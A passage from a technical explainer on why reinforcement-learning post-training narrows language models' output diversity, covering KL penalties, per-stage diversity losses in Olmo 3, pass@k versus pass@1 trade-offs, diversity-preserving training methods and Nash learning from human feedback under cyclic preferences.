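| MARA | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

MARA improved the score, and the forward version also gave more kinds of answer. The ordinary version's gain in kinds of answer was about as large as the standard error of 0.25. Semantic diversity, which measures how far apart the answers' embeddings are, fell below its starting value under every method, including MARA.

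In two drug-design tasks, MARA found about 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules than REINVENT, the method it modified, but results often varied between runs by more than that. MARA did not clearly find more structurally different groups of molecules. The strongest evidence for it therefore comes from the task with two possible outputs, where the right target is obvious.

### When training misses a diverse target

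The runs with the ordinary penalty also show that the optimum isn't the whole explanation. Most of them settled on 1, which the reference model favored. The others can't have reached their optimum, because when the rewards are equal, the optimum keeps 1 more likely than 2.

One reason is that a weak penalty acts slowly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes collapse to expected reward itself, and argues that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The optimum for tied answers is the same at every β, so it needs no tuning, but β does affect how fast training approaches it. Under natural policy gradient, a departure from the reference odds shrinks at the rate β. At β = 0.001, halving it takes about 700 units of time, whereas the slot-machine policy became almost deterministic in 100.

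A model may also be unable to represent the target. Dymetman shows this with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, in which a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and about 35% of the reference model's outputs are correct. The trained policy is a *bigram* model, which chooses each symbol based only on the one before it. It chooses the last symbol without access to the first, so it can't reproduce the filtered model.

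| β | What the trained policy produces |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000 37% of the time, the rest spread over about 18 other sequences |
| 0.2 | 000 63%, 111 20%, 222 14% |
| 0.1 | 000 97% |
| 0.05 | 000 99.3% |

This policy can easily be right by copying the previous symbol, so training with a small β first narrows it to the three constant sequences. Dymetman attributes the collapse to the limits of the model class. Those limits explain why the other six correct sequences disappear together, but they can't fully explain why 111 and 222 disappear too. A bigram model that picks its first symbol at random and then copies it is always correct, and it can stay closer to the reference model than one that always writes 000. The loss of 111 and 222 must therefore come from the way training searches for the optimum.

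Dymetman's follow-up supports this. Even when the policy could represent the filtered model, training from the reference model collapsed at small β. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the problem.

He calls the extension to real language models a qualitative prediction, not a guarantee. He also suggests minimizing the forward KL from the filtered model to the policy, which rewards covering all the correct answers. But in the toy problem, the bigram policy with the lowest forward KL was correct only 39% of the time. A policy that can't represent the ideal mixture may lose either variety or accuracy.

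Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, found a similar trade-off in planning. They trained a one-layer transformer, the type of network used in language models, to find paths between nodes in a 100-node graph, where many pairs of nodes had several valid paths. Without a penalty, the model reached 100% training accuracy, then kept losing variety until it gave only one path for each pair. With a penalty, it kept many paths but its training accuracy stayed lower. A stronger penalty preserved more variety and lowered training accuracy further.

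Their analysis of the penalty also shows how training can get stuck. When training stops changing the policy, the probability of each possible next node is either exactly zero or given by an exponential formula like the one for G. A path with zero probability is never sampled, so training can't restore it.

A less explicit reward for variety can still produce it when the target is easy to represent. Nicolicioiu and colleagues trained a policy over 100 actions, where two separate groups of 25 earned the reward. GRPO covered both groups at every positive β they tried. Self-distillation, which shows a copy of the model a correct answer and trains the model to match that copy's probabilities, collapsed onto one group at every β. This method favors answers that resemble common correct ones, so its optimum can be narrower than the reference model even when all the correct answers are equally good.

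### How much variety chat models lose

In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues reported that RLHF reduced the variety among a model's answers to the same prompt and, to some extent, among its answers to different prompts. Many later studies also found reduced variety, but their conclusions differed on which stage of training was responsible.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the losses through Olmo 3, a family of open models with published versions from every stage. Two of its lines, Think and Instruct, go through the same three stages:

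1. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate example answers.
2. DPO uses pairs of answers and aims at the same optimum G without a separate reward model.
3. Reinforcement learning uses checkable rewards, in this case without a KL penalty.

A third line, RL-Zero, applies only reinforcement learning to the original model. The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers' embeddings were. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

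| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Preference training removed a substantial share of the variety in Instruct but very little in Think, which had already lost most of it. The largest loss in both lines came from imitation. Karouzos and colleagues link this to the data, since Think learned from the answers of only two other models while Instruct used a broader mix. Instruct began its fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, which complicates the comparison.

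RL-Zero kept almost all its diversity without any KL penalty, but it also changed little. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its versions answered 50% to 61% correctly, compared with 56% for the original model and 93% for Think.

Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of the loss remained on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with about 60% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. An overall fall in diversity can therefore come mainly from fewer errors or mainly from less variety among correct answers.

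The trade-off was sharpest in fiction. Training reduced the effective number of different stories among 16 attempts from 6.9 to about 2.6, but a language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. The trained models also used more varied wording, which, as with the metaphors about time, can make a repeated idea harder to notice.

Other researchers attribute more of the loss of diversity to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu, which found that supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After preference training, for between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, every answer had the same meaning. The Olmo results suggest that the stage responsible depends on how varied the model's outputs still are when it reaches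 that stage. On a factual question, users may want answers that all mean the same thing, provided they are true.

### Do human raters prefer the familiar?

A rival explanation is that the loss of variety begins in the ratings, before any algorithm optimizes for them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a *typicality bias*, in which people who compare answers systematically prefer familiar text to unusual text. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) credits the idea to 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues.

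The formula for the optimum shows how a slight bias could have a large effect. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters' preference for familiar answers adds α ln π_ref(y) to each answer's score. Without this bias, the optimum would keep the reference odds between the two answers, but the bias raises those odds to the power 1 + α/β. If α = 0.1 and the reference odds are 2 to 1, the odds become 4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and 2¹¹, or about 2,000, to 1 at β = 0.01.

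The two explanations are compatible, because biased ratings turn a tie into a small gap and a weak penalty magnifies it. The first suggests improving the ratings and the second changing the objective. A third option, called verbalized sampling, leaves the model unchanged. It asks the model to list several answers with their probabilities, then picks one from the list at random. Geng and colleagues used similar lists to get more variety from a model under greedy decoding.

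*I've Seen How This Goes* predicts from typicality bias that a model should be less diverse after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. The Olmo averages fit this prediction, but they don't establish that typicality bias is the cause, because a weak penalty would magnify real differences in quality too. A better test would compare ratings of equally good answers that differ only in familiarity, then train on those ratings with and without a correction for the bias.

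Raters also can't be directly responsible for the 62% that Think lost during fine-tuning, because that stage involved no comparisons between answers. The two models Think imitated might have passed on habits from their own preference training. Repetitive examples can have a similar effect without any rating. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters named Elias to 3,053 stories in the data used for its later training.

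## Drawing many answers to one question: when variety raises the score

The case for deterministic policies has so far depended on each answer receiving its own reward. But a programmer who tests ten candidate programs needs only one to pass, so the relevant measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

Suppose that 60% of problems are of type A and 40% are of type B, and that the model can't tell them apart. Method A solves only type A, and method B solves only type B. If the model uses method A with probability q, a single answer is correct with probability

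0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q.

This is a straight line, as with the slot machines, so the model should always use method A and succeed 60% of the time.

With two independent answers, the model fails on a type A problem only if it uses method B twice, and on a type B problem only if it uses method A twice. It therefore succeeds with probability

1 − 0.6(1 − q)² − 0.4q².

This curve peaks at q = 0.6, where the model succeeds 76% of the time. Always using method A would give only 60%, because the second answer would repeat the first. At q = 0.6, however, each answer taken alone is correct only 52% of the time.

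| Answers drawn, k | Best probability of method A | Success with k answers | Success with one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 76% | 52% |
| 4 | 53% | 94% | 51% |
| 8 | 51% | 99.6% | 50% |

A model could do even better if its prompt included "attempt 1" or "attempt 2". It could then use method A first and method B second, which solves every problem in two attempts. Independent draws need seven attempts to pass 99%, because they often repeat a method. The score rises because the attempts vary, and the model needs randomness to vary them only when, like the absent-minded driver, it can't tell one attempt from the other.

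The benefit also depends on the model's uncertainty about the problem's type. If it could recognize the type, it would use the right method every time. If the model solves a given problem with probability p, pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, which rises with p. So variety raises pass@k only when the model doesn't know which approach will work.

Pass@k is the right goal only if something can pick out the correct answer afterwards, such as unit tests for a program or software that checks a proof. Without a checker, someone who draws two answers and picks one at random succeeds 52% of the time in the example, less than the 60% from always using method A. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) adds that many applications don't have the time or budget for several attempts, so single-answer accuracy often remains a firm requirement.

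### Does reinforcement learning reduce the number of problems a model can solve?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after training on checkable answers. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on six sets of mathematics problems, drawing up to 128 or 1,024 answers per problem. The trained models did better with one answer per problem, but the original models overtook them as the number of answers grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the original 32B model led by about 9 points with 128 answers per problem. Tests on programming and on problems with images showed the same pattern.

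In a more controlled experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows the results on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH500, an easier test.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
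| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Pass@1 nearly tripled on the harder test, while pass@256 fell by about 5 points. On MATH500, pass@256 rose at first and ended less than a point below where it started. Whether pass@256 fell also depended on the algorithm. When Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, three finished with pass@256 slightly above the original model's on the held-out Omni-MATH problems, and all six did on MATH500. The fall is therefore clearest after long training on hard problems.

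Adding randomness after training recovered only a little of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, it still scored below the original at large k. Training with a KL penalty (β = 0.001) gave about the same pass@1 as training without one, but a much lower pass@128. Training the model to imitate a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised the whole pass@k curve.

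The two-method example shows how average accuracy can rise while coverage falls. If training raises the probability of method A from 60% to 90%, pass@1 rises from 52% to 58%, but pass@8 falls from 99.3% to 82.8%. The model now solves type A problems almost every time but type B problems much less often. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes the results of Yue and colleagues to this polarization of success rates across problems.

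Pass@1 barely falls when a model loses the ability to solve a problem that it solved only occasionally. Suppose a model solves one problem 2% of the time. Losing that ability lowers pass@1 on the problem by 2 points, but lowers pass@128 by about 92 points. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting which problems the original model could solve and the trained one can't, as well as the final score.

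*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a general version of the example for a policy that chooses among a fixed list of strategies with the same probabilities for every problem. If each strategy solves some problems that no other strategy solves, any change in the probabilities that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. Raising one strategy's probability lowers another's, so the policy succeeds less often on the problems that only the other strategy solves.

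Mixing strategies doesn't always raise the score, even when each strategy is the best one for some problem. Liu gives an example with three strategies and three problems, in which the third strategy solves the problems with probabilities 0.96, 0.96 and 1. The other two strategies are each slightly better on one problem but much worse on the third problem. Moving probability from both of them to the third strategy can raise the average score without lowering the score on any problem.

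Even when training must lower the success rate on some problem, the original model overtakes the trained one at large k only if the hardest problems are among those that get worse. At large k, the easier ones are solved almost every time. Liu proves that the original model must overtake the trained one if, in addition, only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. The two-method example meets this condition because type B problems are the harder ones and method B is the weaker method. If each problem has its own policy and training follows the exact gradient, the original model never overtakes the trained one, because every problem's success rate can only rise.

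Liu concludes that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model can solve. The theorem doesn't establish this for real models, because it assumes a fixed list of strategies with fixed success rates. It doesn't apply to a model that learns a new method or learns to carry out an old one more reliably.

### Lucky guesses and problems newly solved

One objection to the pass@k comparisons is that a model can guess a numerical answer after faulty reasoning, and a large k gives it many chances to do so. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct, with another language model judging the reasoning. The researchers compared Qwen2.5-32B with a trained version on five mathematics benchmarks. They also read answers themselves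 and confirmed that the original model often reached correct results through flawed reasoning.

Pass@k on mathematics therefore somewhat overstates the original model's ability. But Yue and colleagues also read solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. On GSM8K, the original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a program has to pass all its tests.

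Another objection is that a fall in the total can hide new successes. On the 2024 AIME, the trained 7B model of Yue and colleagues solved 19 of 30 problems, all among the 23 that the original model solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early on, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable.

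They attribute the losses to training for too long on problems the model can already solve. If one success in eight attempts reflects a true success rate of 1/8, the model's chance of failing 256 times in a row is about 10⁻¹⁵. Further training on that problem can't noticeably raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the policy. One success in eight may also be luck, though, and a problem with a true success rate of 0.1% has a pass@256 of only 23%, which further training could still raise. In their experiment, the share of problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64% over 20 passes through the training data. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

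Chen and colleagues then trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. On these problems, training can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else. GRPO would learn nothing when every answer is wrong, just as it learns nothing when every answer is correct. Pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't have to reduce coverage, and that the choice of training problems matters.

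The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) similarly suggests that training mostly helps the model choose among solutions it already knows when the original model can already solve the problem, but may produce new abilities on problems slightly too hard for it. The experiments above used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show what much longer training does to larger models.

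### Training for the best of k answers

If a system will draw k answers and check them all, developers can train the model for pass@k directly. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) credits Tang and colleagues with being the first to do this through reinforcement learning. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, extended the idea to rewards other than right or wrong by scoring each set of answers by its best reward instead of its average. Four drafts that score 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9 would count as 0.9 rather than 0.425.

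For a problem with success probability p, the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of p multiplied by k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. Barakat and colleagues point out that this factor is never negative, so on any single problem the pass@k gradient never opposes the pass@1 gradient. Training on pass@k only changes the weight each problem gets. With k = 8, a problem the model solves 5% of the time gets a weight of 5.6, and one it solves half the time gets 0.06.

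Training for pass@10 can conflict with training for pass@1 when problems share a policy. Barakat and colleagues illustrate this with two prompts that look almost identical to the model but need opposite answers. The model gets the first right 86% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Training for pass@10 gives nearly all the weight to the second prompt, and the changes that improve performance on it worsen performance on the first. One large training step raises average pass@10 from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowers average pass@1 from 0.48 to 0.46.

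They measured this trade-off in a real model by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 in five runs of 500 steps. On 500 held-out mathematics problems, pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. Pass@1 fell by more than pass@8 rose, so the trade would make sense only for a system that always checks several answers. The experiment covered one small model and one value of k, and the size of the trade-off could be quite different for others.

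Training for a particular k may not even give the best result at that k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead aims to maximize ln p. The gradient of ln p is the sum of the gradients of pass@1, pass@2, pass@3 and so on, weighted by 1, 1/2, 1/3, etc. This gives each problem a weight of 1/p.

| Success probability | Weight, pass@1 | Weight, pass@8 | Weight, ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
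| 5% | 1 | 5.6 | 20 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.06 | 2 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.0000008 | 1.1 |

Hard problems still count for more, but the model keeps learning from the others. In the paper's experiments, this method beat pass@16 training on pass@16 and ordinary reward maximization on pass@1. The researchers suspect that combining many values of k makes better use of the training signal, but they haven't tested this explanation.

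If the model never solves a problem during training, every set of answers earns zero, so no choice of k helps. *POPE* (2026) tried pass@8 training to keep easy problems from interfering with progress on hard ones, but according to Barakat and colleagues, the interference remained.

### Matching a target distribution

Another approach is to decide how much probability each good answer should get and train the policy toward that target, as UCPO and MARA do in different ways. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets the target within each group of sampled answers. An answer with reward r gets a share proportional to e^(r/α), where α controls how evenly the target spreads. With α = 1 and three answers that earn 1, 1 and 0, the target shares are 42%, 42% and 16%. The paper's method, DMPO, adds a penalty to GRPO's loss equal to the average squared difference between these targets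 and the shares implied by the model's own probabilities, adjusted for length. If one good answer has a much larger share than an equally good one, the penalty pulls them together. An answer that doesn't appear in the group has no target, so the method can't bring back a solution that the model has stopped sampling.

Li and colleagues tested DMPO on ten hard optimization tasks, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. They measured how often the model's solution obeyed the rules and compared its quality with that of a standard algorithm's solution. If the algorithm finds a 100-kilometer route and the model finds one of 125 kilometers, the quality ratio is 80%. A route that breaks the rules scores zero.

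| Training method | Valid solutions | Quality ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 55.7% | 38.4% |
| GRPO for pass@k, first version | 56.0% | 33.3% |
| GRPO for pass@k, second version | 62.7% | 34.8% |
| DMPO | 61.9% | 43.1% |

DMPO also raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests from 42.5% to 44.5%. But Li and colleagues inferred diversity from solution quality instead of counting different solutions, assuming that a model that keeps exploring finds better routes. They also report that DMPO's entropy was lower than GRPO's, which doesn't settle whether its solutions were more diverse.

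### Requests with many good answers

Someone who asks for café names or story ideas often wants several different suggestions, and no checker will narrow them down to one. As with pass@k, the value then depends on the whole set, but here a good set needs more than one good suggestion.

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces *mode-conditioned* training, in which a line such as "You are role 3" tells the model which of several answers to give. The role numbers have no assigned meaning. They provide the coordination missing from independent draws, like the labels "attempt 1" and "attempt 2" in the two-method example. Training works as follows:

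1. The model answers a request in six different roles.
2. A reward model scores the quality of each answer.
3. Each answer that passes a quality threshold earns a bonus for its distance from the most similar of the other five. The threshold depends on how well the original model answered the same request.
4. GRPO updates the model, with penalties for excessive length, switching languages and faulty formatting.

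Measuring the distance to the nearest answer matters because, with an average distance, one unusual answer would raise the scores of a group of near-copies. The quality threshold matters too, because when the researchers rewarded only diversity, accuracy on general tests collapsed once the model answered in its roles. Giving roles to the untrained model produced some variety, but answers from the full method were 77% farther apart.

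When a user wants only one answer, leaving out the role line returns the model to its ordinary behavior. Without that line, a trained Qwen3-8B averaged 73.2% on seven general benchmarks, up from 62.9% before training, so gaining variety didn't lower its single-answer accuracy. Most of the improvement came from two multiple-choice tests.

The next table shows the trained model's results when it used its roles, with and without "thinking" (reasoning at length before answering). The model responds to open-ended requests in NoveltyBench, proposes hypotheses that could explain a dataset in HypoBench, and suggests ideas for future research papers in PreScience. Diversity is the Vendi score, the effective number of distinct answers. Each benchmark has its own quality scale.

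| Benchmark | Thinking | Diversity, before | Diversity, after | Quality, before | Quality, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoveltyBench | off | 2.36 | 4.19 | 4.58 | 5.47 |
| NoveltyBench | on | 2.67 | 7.63 | 4.90 | 3.39 |
| HypoBench | off | 1.91 | 4.91 | 4.03 | 3.80 |
| HypoBench | on | 2.05 | 8.06 | 3.93 | 3.71 |
| PreScience | off | 1.94 | 2.10 | 4.25 | 3.96 |
| PreScience | on | 1.83 | 2.10 | 3.79 | 3.68 |

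Quality fell in five of the six comparisons, most sharply on NoveltyBench with thinking turned on. The paper's claim that the method improves both quality and diversity is based on a chart that measures quality as accuracy on the seven general benchmarks, not as the quality of the varied answers.

The diversity gains also depend on how diversity is measured. The Vendi score here uses embeddings, and the training bonus is a distance between embeddings, so training directly rewarded something close to what the score measures. The researchers also trained a separate classifier to predict whether two answers imply each other. On open-ended chat requests with thinking off, the average distance between embeddings rose from 0.13 to 0.48, while the classifier's diversity score rose only from 0.40 to 0.47.

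In one of the paper's examples, the models had to name a well-received book that often appears in lists of top books. The original model named *To Kill a Mockingbird* in all six samples. The trained model named six different books, one for each role: *The Night Fire*, *The Night Circus*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Night Tiger*, *The Midnight Library* and *The Great Gatsby*. A reader gets more choice, but four of the six titles contain "night" or "midnight", and *The Night Fire*, a crime novel, fits the request less well than *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

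## Preferences that run in a circle: training as a game between answers

Suppose one third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Each rater has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a circle. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who studied voting.

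A reward model can't reproduce these majorities because it gives each answer one score, and A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if no comparison is tied, scores can match the majority preference on every pair if and only if there is no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so checking triples is enough.

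A developer can still fit scores to cyclic preferences, but the result is misleading. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 80% prefer C to A. If the training data compare each pair equally often, the usual reward model gives A and B the same score and puts C about 0.41 higher. It therefore predicts that 60% of people prefer C to either of the others, when 80% prefer it to A and only 40% prefer it to B. A policy that maximizes this score always answers C, although most people prefer B to C.

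The winner also depends on which answers the raters compared. Munos, Valko and colleagues prove in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that the fitted scores reproduce each answer's average win rate against the answers in the data. If 80% of those answers are B and the rest are split evenly between A and C, A gets the highest score. B gets it if 80% are C, and C gets it if 80% are A. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons from the latest model and retraining on them could therefore cycle through the three answers indefinitely, like the poker players in self-play.

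### A policy that no other policy beats

*Nash learning from human feedback*, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the single score. It trains a *preference model* that reads two answers to the same prompt and estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y′. Two policies then play a game in which each draws an answer, and each policy's payoff is the probability that a person prefers its answer:

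P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) π′(y′) P(y ≻ y′).

The goal is to find the policy π that does best against its strongest opponent π′. The game is symmetric, so by the minimax theorem this policy wins at least half of its comparisons against every other policy.

In the example, suppose the policy answers A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. Counting two identical answers as half a win, an opponent who always answers A wins with probability 0.5a + 0.7b + 0.2c. The probability is 0.3a + 0.5b + 0.6c for an opponent who always answers B, and 0.8a + 0.4b + 0.5c for one who always answers C. All three equal one half when a = 1/6, b = 1/2 and c = 1/3, so no opponent can do better than 50% against this mix. By comparison, a policy that always answers A loses 80% of comparisons to C, one that always answers B loses 70% to A, and one that always answers C loses 60% to B.

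In any cycle of three answers, each answer's equilibrium probability is proportional to the winning margin between the *other* two. B beats C by 10 points above an even split, C beats A by 30 and A beats B by 20, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 10 : 30 : 20. B is the most likely answer even though it has the narrowest win, because it must be played often enough for its 10-point win over C to offset C's 30-point win over A. As in matching pennies, a player's mix depends on what would make the opponent indifferent.

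The next table changes only the comparison between C and A.

| People who prefer C to A | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 51% | 32% | 3% | 65% |
| 49% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, A beats both other answers, so the equilibrium becomes the deterministic policy that always answers A. Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive than the highest-scoring answer to small changes in the population. That holds while the majorities stay the same, but here a shift of two percentage points triples A's probability and eliminates C, which had been the most common answer.

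### Which answers the equilibrium includes

An answer that a majority prefers to every other answer is a *Condorcet winner*. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is deterministic if a Condorcet winner exists and mixed otherwise. A policy that always gives the same answer wins at least half its comparisons against every opponent only if nothing beats that answer. If a Condorcet winner exists, any policy that sometimes gives another answer loses to the policy that always gives the winner. A mixed equilibrium needs at least three answers, because with two answers and no tie, one is a Condorcet winner.

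A cycle therefore isn't enough to make the equilibrium mixed. In one of their examples, three answers beat each other in a circle, but a fourth beats all three with 51% to 53% of the vote, so the equilibrium policy always gives the fourth.

Without a Condorcet winner, the equilibrium uses only answers from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers that each beat everything outside the group, but it may not use all of them. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers, all in the Smith set, in which the equilibrium chooses three of them with probability one third each and never chooses the fourth. Two thirds of people prefer the fourth answer to the first, but only one third prefer it to each of the other two, so it wins only 44% of comparisons against the mix.

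These results are fairly robust to errors in the preference model. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) replace the preference probability with other payoffs and work out which properties still hold. For the game to find a Condorcet winner, the payoff needs to do little more than exceed its even-split value when a majority prefers the answer and fall below it when a minority does. Staying inside the Smith set also requires the payoffs for the two orderings of a pair to balance. A preference model that favors whichever answer comes first violates this requirement, and Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use don't guarantee it.

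The exact probabilities are less robust. If the payoff is the logarithm of the odds instead of the probability, the equilibrium in the first example becomes about 15%, 53% and 32%. If the payoff depends only on which answer the majority prefers, each answer gets a third. All three payoffs meet the conditions, so the probabilities of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 partly depend on which payoff the designer chose.

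The highest-scoring answer can also differ from the majority's choice when there is no cycle. Suppose two raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C and three others rank them C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others by three votes to two, so Nash learning produces a policy that always answers C. Liu and colleagues note that A has the best average rank and would get the highest fitted score. Calling this a failure of scoring assumes that majorities are the right standard. Nobody ranks A last, while two of the five raters rank C last, so some people would consider A the better compromise.

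### How common cycles are

With three answers, there are six possible rankings. Liu and colleagues randomly divided a population among these rankings many times and found cycles in about 6% of cases. The frequency is similar with only three raters. If each picks one of the six rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (5.6%) produce a cycle.

Cycles become much more likely with more answers. Liu and colleagues prove that if at least three raters rank the answers at random, the probability of having no cycles falls exponentially with the number of answers. The probability of a Condorcet winner also approaches zero, but more slowly. With three raters, it falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers, so having 100 times as many answers makes a winner about ten times less likely. With many raters, the rate is close to one over the number of answers.

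Both results extend to a model in which some answers are better than others. Each rater builds a ranking from the top down, choosing each answer from those remaining with probability proportional to its fixed weight. The rates stay the same, up to logarithmic factors, as long as the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest stays bounded.

But under this model, the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is its weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the formula of the usual reward model, with the logarithm of the weight as the score. So if the weights differ, the majorities in a large enough panel will follow the weights and form no cycle. The theorem's cycles arise when a fixed number of raters judge an ever larger number of answers. They are a problem for a developer who has only a few raters per prompt, but they don't show that the wider population has cyclic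 preferences.

Different wordings also count as separate answers. If raters' preferences among three phrasings of the same advice form a cycle, the equilibrium varies the phrasing without giving the user any new ideas.

Finding out how often cycles occur in practice requires data. Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found cyclic preferences in real data. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 papers for the claim that human preferences often fail to form a consistent order. For Nash learning, the important measures are how often cycles appear among good answers to the same prompt and how large their margins are.

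Munos and colleagues trained 14 versions of a model that summarizes text and had another language model, PaLM 2 Large, compare every pair. Three of the versions formed a cycle. The version trained with an ordinary reward model beat one trained by self-play 51.1% of the time, the self-play version beat one that averaged its past policies 51.2% of the time, and the averaged version beat the reward-trained one 51.0% of the time. Margins this small could easily be noise. One version beat all 13 others, with win rates from 53% to 98%, so both players would always choose it in a Nash equilibrium over the 14. The judge was a language model and the comparison was between whole models, so the results are weak evidence about human preferences between individual answers.

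### Why a 40% minority can receive no weight

If 60% of people prefer A to B and there are no other answers, A is the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium never gives B. A policy that answered B with probability q would win only 0.5 − 0.1q of its comparisons against one that always answers A. The equilibrium also never gives B if the split is 51% to 49%. Disagreement alone doesn't produce a mixed equilibrium, because mixing requires the majorities to form a cycle. A group outvoted 60 to 40 on every question would never get its preferred answer.

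One might instead want a policy that matches the population, answering A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Shi and colleagues call this *preference matching*, following earlier work by Xiao and colleagues. When preferences can be described by giving each answer a single score, the matching policy gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The usual Nash game doesn't produce a matching policy, so Shi and colleagues asked whether a different payoff could.

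They consider payoffs that a developer could calculate from pairwise preferences. The payoff is a fixed constant when both players give the same answer. Otherwise it is a smooth function of the ratio between the two answers' target probabilities, and the function can't depend on how many possible answers there are. They prove that no such payoff works for every possible target, where working means that the target is the unique equilibrium. For the target to be the unique equilibrium, all of the opponent's possible answers must earn the same against it. Solving that condition for the payoff gives a formula that contains the number of possible answers, which contradicts the assumption that the function can't depend on that number.

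If the number of possible answers is known, the payoffs can be set so that the mix of answers matches the preference split. For the 60–40 split, the first player earns 1 when the two players give the same answer, loses 2/3 for giving A against B, and loses 3/2 for giving B against A. When the first player answers A 60% of the time, the average payoff is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3/2 = 0 against A and −0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0 against B, so the opponent is indifferent between A and B. This works because the game is a version of matching pennies. With three possible answers, the payoff for giving the same answer would have to rise to 2. The number of texts a language model can write is enormous and unknown, so a developer can't set this payoff.

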